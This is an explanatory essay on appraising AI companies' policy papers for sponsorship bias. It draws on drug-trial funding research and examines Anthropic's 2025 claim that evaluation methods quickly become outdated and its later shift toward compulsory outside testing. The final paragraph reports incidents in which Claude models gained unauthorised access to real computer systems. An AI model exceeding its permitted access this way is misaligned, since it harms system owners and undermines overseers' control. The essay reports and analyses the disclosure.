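In an experiment published in 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. Physicians were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial than after a poor one, but they also marked down trials with industry funding. Their odds of being willing to prescribe were about half (0.52 times) what they were when the same trial had public funding. If 60% would have prescribed the drug after a publicly funded trial, only about 44% would have done so after an industry-funded one.

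The physicians discounted strong trials as much as weak ones. Some discount is reasonable given Cochrane's findings, but a large, well-run trial leaves a sponsor less room to tilt the result, so it should lose less credibility than a sloppy one. An asterisk in an AI report could likewise lead readers to discount strong and weak evidence equally.

#### Does funding cause the bias?

Defenders of industry research dispute what such comparisons mean. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, an article on regulatory science, points out that government-funded scientists may feel pressure too, in their case to find harm. It also suggests that companies may fund scientists who already agree with them, rather than changing scientists' views by funding them.

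AI companies plausibly attract researchers who already share their views. Someone who fears catastrophic risks may choose to work at Anthropic, and someone who thinks the fears are overblown may prefer Meta. Their policy papers could then be sincere and still lean the way their employers would like. It makes little difference to readers whether this lean comes from hiring or from managers suppressing results, but it matters more for remedies. Promising researchers the freedom to publish would help against suppression, but would do little if the company had hired only people who agreed with it.

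#### What carries over to policy papers

Two of Cochrane's findings seem to apply to company papers on AI. First, a well-conducted study can still be biased, because the bias can lie in the choice of question. OpenAI can accurately measure how people use its coding agent and still choose the measurements that make AI look useful. Second, a study's conclusions may not match its results, so a reader short of time should look first at the figures in a company paper and then check whether the recommendations follow from them.

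The ratio doesn't carry over to policy papers. Reviewers could calculate it because hundreds of studies had tested whether a treatment works, and the results could be scored in the same way. There is no such score for whether Congress should override state AI laws. Drug companies also have to register most trials in advance and give regulators detailed data, whereas a company writing about AI policy can decide what to count after seeing the numbers. That is a reason to discount a policy paper more heavily than a drug trial. However, a drug's maker always wants the drug to work, while AI companies disagree with one another about open models, export controls and licences, so a reader can at least compare one company's paper with another's.

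### Appraising one claim

In its 7 July 2025 post proposing a transparency law, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". The claim has been influential, and versions of it appear in several companies' papers. It combines a fact, a forecast and a recommendation, which each need different support.

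| Part of the claim | Kind | Support in the post | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for evaluating models have been going out of date within months | Fact | No example, figure or source | Anyone, from published test scores |
| They will keep doing so, and a fixed standard would soon be obsolete | Forecast | The pace of technological change | Nobody at the time |
| The law should require disclosure and keep any standards light | Recommendation | Several developers already had similar safety frameworks | Depends on the alternatives and on values |

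#### Who gains

Anthropic and other developers that already had safety frameworks had an interest in the conclusion, because a developer that chooses its own tests can't fail one set by the government. Outside evaluators had the most to lose, because a law without required testing would create no demand for their work. The public would have gained something from the proposal, since companies could no longer withdraw disclosures that had been voluntary. These interests don't show whether tests really go out of date, but they are a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

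#### Independent evidence on the fact

There is some independent evidence that models improve quickly on difficult tests. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked three hard benchmarks that researchers had introduced in 2023. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, the best score rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in about a year. On the other two, scores rose by roughly 49 and 19 percentage points. The Index isn't fully independent, because its steering committee included Anthropic's Jack Clark and a Google executive, but this matters little here because the scores are public and other people can rerun the tests. The phrase "within months" slightly exaggerates the pace on these benchmarks, but progress was rapid.

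The implications are less clear, because a test can become outdated in two ways. The first is that all new models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on a virology test, and every new model scored 90%, the test would still correctly identify all of them as needing safeguards. The second is dangerous, because a model can do something harmful that the old test doesn't cover, and so doesn't trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's post doesn't distinguish between the two, and rising benchmark scores are evidence only of the first.

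#### From the fact to the recommendation

The recommendation is the weakest part of the post. Tests age quickly, which is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but the post uses this to support a much broader conclusion. Many possible standards don't name a test. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days, to protect model weights from theft, or to let a qualified outsider examine a model still applies when a benchmark becomes outdated. Europe's code of practice, which Anthropic signed, usually requires outside evaluators for the most powerful models but leaves the choice of tests open.

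A reader in July 2025 could have compared company documents with independent experts' views of the same facts. California's expert group had recommended both transparency and outside assessment in its draft that March. The group knew that the science of testing was young but didn't think this was a reason to leave testing to the developers.

#### The position eleven months later

By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for much more than disclosure. Evaluation methods were still changing fast, and its new framework still left particular tests out of the law. But Anthropic now thought outside evaluation should be compulsory despite the pace of change, with government and industry building up the supply of evaluators "in parallel".

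This wasn't a plain reversal. The 2025 post had described its proposal as an interim step, to last while people agreed on better standards. Anthropic could also argue that flawed tests become worth having once the danger is great enough:

require testing if (harm the tests would prevent) > (cost of the tests, including their mistakes)

On this view, Claude Mythos Preview increased the left side, and the right side hardly changed. This defence is coherent, and it shows how much the 2025 recommendation depended on a judgement about risk that was missing from the sentence on outdated methods. A legislator who accepted the fact in 2025 but set the recommendation aside would have had little to revise in 2026.

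#### What a reader loses by discounting everything

A reader who ignored company documents because of all this would have missed Anthropic's reason for changing its mind, which was that Mythos Preview had found software flaws. Nobody outside the company could have published that discovery first. The claim also advertises the model, so it deserves some skepticism. But it is easy to check, because the organisations that maintain the software have to confirm a flaw before they fix it. An official who doubted Anthropic could have asked a few of them how many of the reports were real.

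Some disclosures deserve hardly any discount. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and said it planned to have METR review them independently. A company can get some credit for openness by publishing such a report, and may hope to do so before a journalist does. Still, the report is like the unfavourable result in the drug example, which is more convincing because it came from the company. METR's review could show whether Anthropic had understood the causes or left anything out, but without the company's report, METR might not have known about the incidents.
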